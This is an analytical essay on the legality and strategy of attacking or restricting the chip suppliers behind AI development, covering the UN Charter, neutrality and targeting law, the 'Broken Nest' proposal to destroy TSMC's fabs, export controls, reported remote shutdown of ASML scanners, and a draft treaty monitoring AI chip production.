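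The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan. It had one under a 1954 defense treaty, but ended that treaty after recognizing Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, a domestic law Congress passed that year, commits the United States to sell Taiwan defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide how to respond, which could lawfully include not fighting.

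American presidents have usually declined to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to discourage both a Chinese invasion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. President Biden said several times that the United States would, but his statements did not bind his successors.

Covert sabotage would test all these commitments. The two treaties apply to an armed attack, and allies might argue for months over whether an unexplained fire or computer failure counted as one. The Taiwan Relations Act covers a wider range of threats, including economic coercion, but requires less in response.

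### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto that. A state can also defend itself, or help another state defend itself, if an armed attack occurs. Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is clearly about to happen.

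Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack, even if a rival fears how the model will be used. The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel justified as self-defense against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter.

The case for attacking a supplier is weaker still. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not amount to an armed attack against that country. A Dutch company does much less than that when it sells a scanner to a Taiwanese chipmaker that makes processors for an American designer.

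The ban on threats matters for MAIM, which relies on them. In 1996 the same court advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be unlawful. A state that threatened to bomb ASML unless its rival stopped an AI project would therefore break the law even if the threat worked and no attack followed.

Beijing would argue that the ban on the use of force protects states from one another and does not apply within China. Many international lawyers disagree, because the ban would be of little use if a government could escape it by claiming territory it had never controlled. Both Korean governments claimed the whole peninsula in 1950, yet the Security Council called the North's invasion of the South a breach of the peace. Taiwan's status is more contested than South Korea's was, and China could veto a similar resolution today.

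### Neutral suppliers in wartime

If the United States and China were already at war, the law of neutrality would protect countries that stayed out. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land warfare makes their territory inviolable and lets their private companies go on exporting to either side, even weapons. Their governments may not supply arms, but they need not stop ASML from selling scanners or SK Hynix from selling HBM.

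A country at war can try to intercept such goods on the way to its enemy. The law of naval warfare has long let it seize contraband, meaning goods useful for war, from neutral ships outside neutral waters, but it can't lawfully bomb the neutral factory that made them.

The convention requires a neutral that restricts exports of war material to apply the same restriction to both sides. The Netherlands allows EUV scanners to go to the fabs that supply American developers, but not to China. In a war, Beijing could say that this policy was not neutral. Lawyers disagree about how much of the old duty of impartiality survives under the UN Charter, which allows states to help the victim of aggression. Even if the Dutch had broken the rule, China could lawfully respond only with measures such as protests and trade restrictions, because a breach of this kind does not justify force.

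### When a factory is a lawful target

A separate body of law governs what warring countries may attack on each other's territory. It would apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan if China invaded, and to South Korea's fabs if South Korea joined the war.

The standard definition of a military target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An ammunition factory clearly meets the first condition, but most states and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that a factory does not meet it if its exports merely earn the government money.

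The United States, which never ratified the protocol, uses a broader definition that includes industries sustaining a war effort. Its lawyers trace this definition to the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed Southern cotton because the Confederacy paid for weapons with it. More recently, American aircraft bombed oil facilities that financed the Islamic State. Critics object that almost any large industry helps to sustain a war, so the broader definition protects little of the economy.

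Chip plants fall between these examples. TSMC makes chips for F-35 fighters as well as phones, so some of its fabs contribute directly to military equipment. A line that packages accelerators for commercial data centers contributes much less, unless the armed forces depend on the AI models that run there. ASML is a step further removed because it makes the machines that make the chips. Under the American definition, all of them could qualify during a long war. But if the United States used that definition to justify bombing SMIC in Shanghai, China could use it to justify bombing TSMC's fabs in Arizona.

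Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality test forbids an attacker to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it expects. A delay to some future AI system is hardly a direct advantage. But the test gives little protection to customers abroad, because lawyers generally don't count a shortage of phones or cars in another country as civilian damage.

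### The "Broken Nest" plan

In *Broken Nest*, the best-known proposal to destroy TSMC's plants, McKinney and Harris (2021) aimed to deter China from invading Taiwan, not to slow AI.

McKinney and Harris started from the military balance. For decades the United States had relied mainly on deterrence by denial, or convincing an enemy that its attack would fail. They thought China could now probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's account, and 14 hours seems very optimistic for an amphibious invasion, but their argument doesn't depend on the analyst's claim.

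They proposed deterrence by punishment instead, so that China would expect to win the island but regret it. Taiwan would prepare for guerrilla resistance and make clear that TSMC's facilities would not survive an invasion, while the United States and its allies would prepare sanctions. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips that China used in 2020, so losing TSMC's chips would halt its high-tech industries during a war. The economic damage would last for years and might weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country.

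The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants only works if Beijing believes it. A Taiwanese government that had just lost a war might prefer to save the island's most valuable industry, and China would know that. McKinney and Harris suggested making the destruction automatic once an invasion was confirmed, and planning to give TSMC's engineers refuge abroad. Taiwan could also threaten chip plants on the mainland.

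Later discussion mostly ignored the second half of McKinney and Harris's plan, in which the United States would reassure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would lose less by waiting. They also wanted the United States to avoid anything that China might take for an act of war. The threat to TSMC would come from Taiwan, and an American strike on the plants would defeat the plan's purpose.

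They cite Sweden as a precedent, which threatened to destroy its iron-ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also kept selling it ore for most of the war, so Germany had something to lose by attacking. China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan than it did in 2021, because it can no longer freely buy the accelerators that TSMC makes.

### O'Brien's remarks and the reaction in Taiwan

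In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, seemed to suggest that the United States itself would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invaded. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) quotes him as saying America and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. He did not say that a plan existed, but he couldn't imagine the plants being intact after a Chinese victory.

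O'Brien compared the idea to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which killed more than 1,000 sailors. France had surrendered, and Britain feared that Germany would take over the ships. The comparison is weak because warships are plainly military targets and Germany could have used a captured fleet fairly quickly. China could do little with a captured fab without foreign parts and the engineers who ran it.

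Eleven days later, at a press conference in Taipei, O'Brien distanced himself from the remarks. According to FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023), he said that the industry would not survive a war with China and that its people would not want to live under Chinese rule. His prediction about the effects of a war does not depend on an American attack.

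The idea came up again that May, when Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference that the United States could warn China it would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Another speaker, the former defense official Michèle Flournoy, immediately objected. A clip of Moulton's remarks spread on Chinese social media without his statement that he wasn't advocating the idea, according to FTV News' *Congressman’s ‘bomb TSMC’ remarks taken out of context* (2023).

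Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded that his forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News. Hioe (2023) points out that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war, which Taiwan's military would resist. American forces sent to defend Taiwan could end up fighting its military. In October 2022, Bloomberg had already quoted an unnamed American official on a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy the plants. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, denied that any such plan was under way, Taiwan News reported at the time.

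The original proposal also fails without Taiwan's cooperation, because McKinney and Harris needed Taipei to threaten to destroy its own factories. Taipei has publicly promised to protect them, so it will have trouble convincing Beijing that it would carry out the threat.

### The case against threatening TSMC

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, published three objections to the idea in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. The first is that chips do not drive China's policy toward Taiwan. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made semiconductors and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming country. If Beijing chose war, it would already have accepted enormous economic losses.

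McCallion makes the same point as a dilemma. If fear of losing Taiwanese chips is enough to keep China from going to war, China will probably wait until it can make its own. If China is prepared to fight the United States, losing the chips won't stop it. He cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35% and America's by 5 to 10%. The destruction of TSMC would add only modestly to those losses.

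McKinney and Harris had anticipated part of this. They agreed that no single punishment would be enough but hoped that several together might be. They noted that China has tolerated the present situation for decades despite calling Taiwan a core interest, so its leaders evidently weigh the consequences. The disagreement is about how much harm those leaders would accept to take Taiwan, which outsiders can't know. The threat might have some effect on an undecided government, but relying on it would be unwise.

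The second objection is that such talk helps Chinese propaganda. In February 2023, before O'Brien spoke, Chinese state media were discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan," and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase the next month. Three days after O'Brien's interview, the state-run Global Times article *US ‘chip war’ puts Taiwan’s semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023) used his remarks as evidence of American hysteria. Taiwanese people who think their main ally plans to wreck their economy may be less willing to fight alongside it.

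The third objection is that destroying the plants is unnecessary because China couldn't run them. The plants depend on machines, parts and service from ASML and from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chen said in 2022 that even if China got the golden hen, it would not be able to lay golden eggs. According to an industry report that McCallion cites, the chip supply chain has at least 50 points where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

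This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, but it assumes that Japan and the Netherlands would keep refusing to supply China long after the fighting had stopped, at great cost to their own companies. An embargo can also end with a peace settlement, while a demolished fab would take years to replace. Someone who wanted to be certain that China never used the plants might therefore still prefer demolition. Most governments would prefer to be able to reverse an embargo, since they would want the plants to supply them with chips again.

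The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also prefers an embargo, and adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips to build missiles for its own defense. That need would matter in a long war, but in a short one Taiwan would mostly fight with the missiles it already had.

All these proposals would also cut off American AI developers, because Nvidia would have no wafers from Taiwan whether China captured the fabs, sanctions idled them or Taiwan blew them up. McCallion cites an industry estimate from 2021 that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices worldwide would lose $490 billion. Replacing the capacity elsewhere would have taken at least three years and $350 billion. Accelerator sales have grown so much since then that the losses would now be considerably larger.

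### Does an American lead make Taiwan a target?

Taiwanese leaders sometimes describe the chip industry as a "silicon shield," because China and the United States would both suffer if a war destroyed it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI could instead make the industry a reason for China to attack. American export controls have reduced what China gets from TSMC's best fabs, while the American lead in AI depends on those fabs. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, taking Taiwan would let them cut off America's supply of Taiwanese chips and achieve unification at the same time.

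China's incentive to cut off Taiwan would be strongest in the next few years, while the United States still depends on the island's chip industry. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to have much independence from it before 2030. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, a Communist Party congress is due late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

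Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a similar argument six months earlier in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He thinks China's relative strength has grown each year, which has favored peace because China could expect better odds by waiting. After an American breakthrough in military AI, however, China would expect its position to get worse and would have reason to act before that happened.

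Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again. He would let Huawei have its chips made at TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best accelerators, but tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment so that SMIC could not replace TSMC. The United States would also pay for more chip production at home. He admits that the plan would help Chinese AI and that he finds parts of it distasteful, even dangerous.

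If McCallion is right that the silicon shield is weak, the plan sacrifices a lot for little deterrence. The Netherlands and Japan would also lose more sales to China under it, while American chip designers would gain a large market. Washington has since moved slightly toward Thompson's position. The H200s that Nvidia apparently held for Chinese customers in January 2026 contain processors made by TSMC.

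Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give several reasons to doubt their scenario. Taiwan's status is above all a political question for Beijing, and AI would only be an additional motive. China's economy is fragile, and its armed forces have little combat experience and have had recent corruption scandals. China's leaders may also think that American predictions about AI are exaggerated. In 2025 they seemed more interested in applying AI in areas such as robotics than in racing to match human intelligence.

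Timing is another reason for doubt. In the simulation of attacks on computing power, later attacks on suppliers cause less delay. China's leaders would therefore have to start a major war based on a forecast of an American breakthrough, well before they could be sure of one.

Leaders don't always reason this carefully, and believing that an attack would work could be enough for them to order one. If China did want to slow American AI by attacking a supplier, Taiwan would be the most tempting of the three. It is close to the mainland and has no defense treaty with the United States, and China's claim to the island already gives it another reason to attack. South Korea and the Netherlands are both US treaty allies, and striking either would not advance any Chinese territorial claim.

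### Export controls and remote shutdown

A supplier's government can slow a rival's program without anyone attacking its factories.

| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect on other customers | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The supplier's government | Small if they apply to one country | Yes, by issuing licenses |
| Remote shutdown of scanners | Reportedly ASML and the Dutch government | Stops EUV production for everyone the fab supplies | Not publicly known |
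| Monitored chip production | The United States, China and the supplier states | Some delay, and possibly limits on growth | Yes, if the parties agree |

Export controls are the only one of these options that governments have tried. The Dutch and American controls have slowed Chinese accelerator production without closing any plants. They are lawful in peacetime, subject to trade agreements, and they don't kill anyone. Their weaknesses are smuggling, stockpiling and the incentive they give the target to build its own industry. They can also provoke retaliation. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's controls on rare earths as a sign that it is increasingly willing to respond with controls of its own.

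Export controls have largely removed any reason for the United States to attack these suppliers. China can't use such controls in the same way, because the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments are unlikely to cut off American customers at its request. China's own export controls cover materials that chipmakers need, but it doesn't make the scanners, packages or HBM.

Remote shutdown is much less certain. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC*, an AI-generated summary of the press coverage, repeats the claim but adds no independent evidence. No one has used such a shutdown in a war.

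If the claim is true, it weakens the case for blowing up the fabs, since their most important machines could be made useless to an invader without explosives. The older DUV scanners might keep working, so the fabs could still make simpler chips. But a shutdown would not protect the supply of AI chips. Production of American accelerators and Apple's phone processors would stop, along with everything else that needed EUV. A Dutch company would also be making a decision for Taiwan's largest company, perhaps while the government in Taipei was still fighting and wanted the fabs to run.

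### Monitoring chip production by treaty

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would put the suppliers under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. Countries would ban the largest training runs, move nearly all AI chips into declared data centers and let inspectors check how the chips are used.

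Inspectors would also monitor new chips from the production of HBM and processor wafers through testing, packaging and assembly, until the accelerators reached a declared data center. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few plants are involved and an accelerator's large memory makes it easy to tell from a phone processor. They admit that China's growing domestic chip industry complicates monitoring.

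The draft treats chips differently from the machines that make them. Members could normally sell accelerators to one another, because an accelerator is useful for only a few years. Chipmaking equipment could go on producing accelerators long after a country had left the treaty, so an Executive Council would have to agree to each transfer. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China.

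Either Beijing or Washington could therefore veto the sale of a Dutch scanner to a Korean fab if the scanner counted as AI chipmaking equipment. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips and restrict research into better ways of making them. ASML, TSMC and the Korean companies would lose much of the growth they are now building for. Makers of phones and PCs might be affected too. The draft allows the council to admit other countries, and the supplier states would have good reason to insist on seats before signing.

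Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty, since most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it will follow the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar agreement could open TSMC's plants to inspectors without settling the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty.

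The draft leaves the detailed monitoring methods to later annexes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The treaty would still let members use force as a last resort to disrupt a project that broke the rules. But they would direct it at the country running the project, and the chip plants would be more useful to them open, with inspectors inside.
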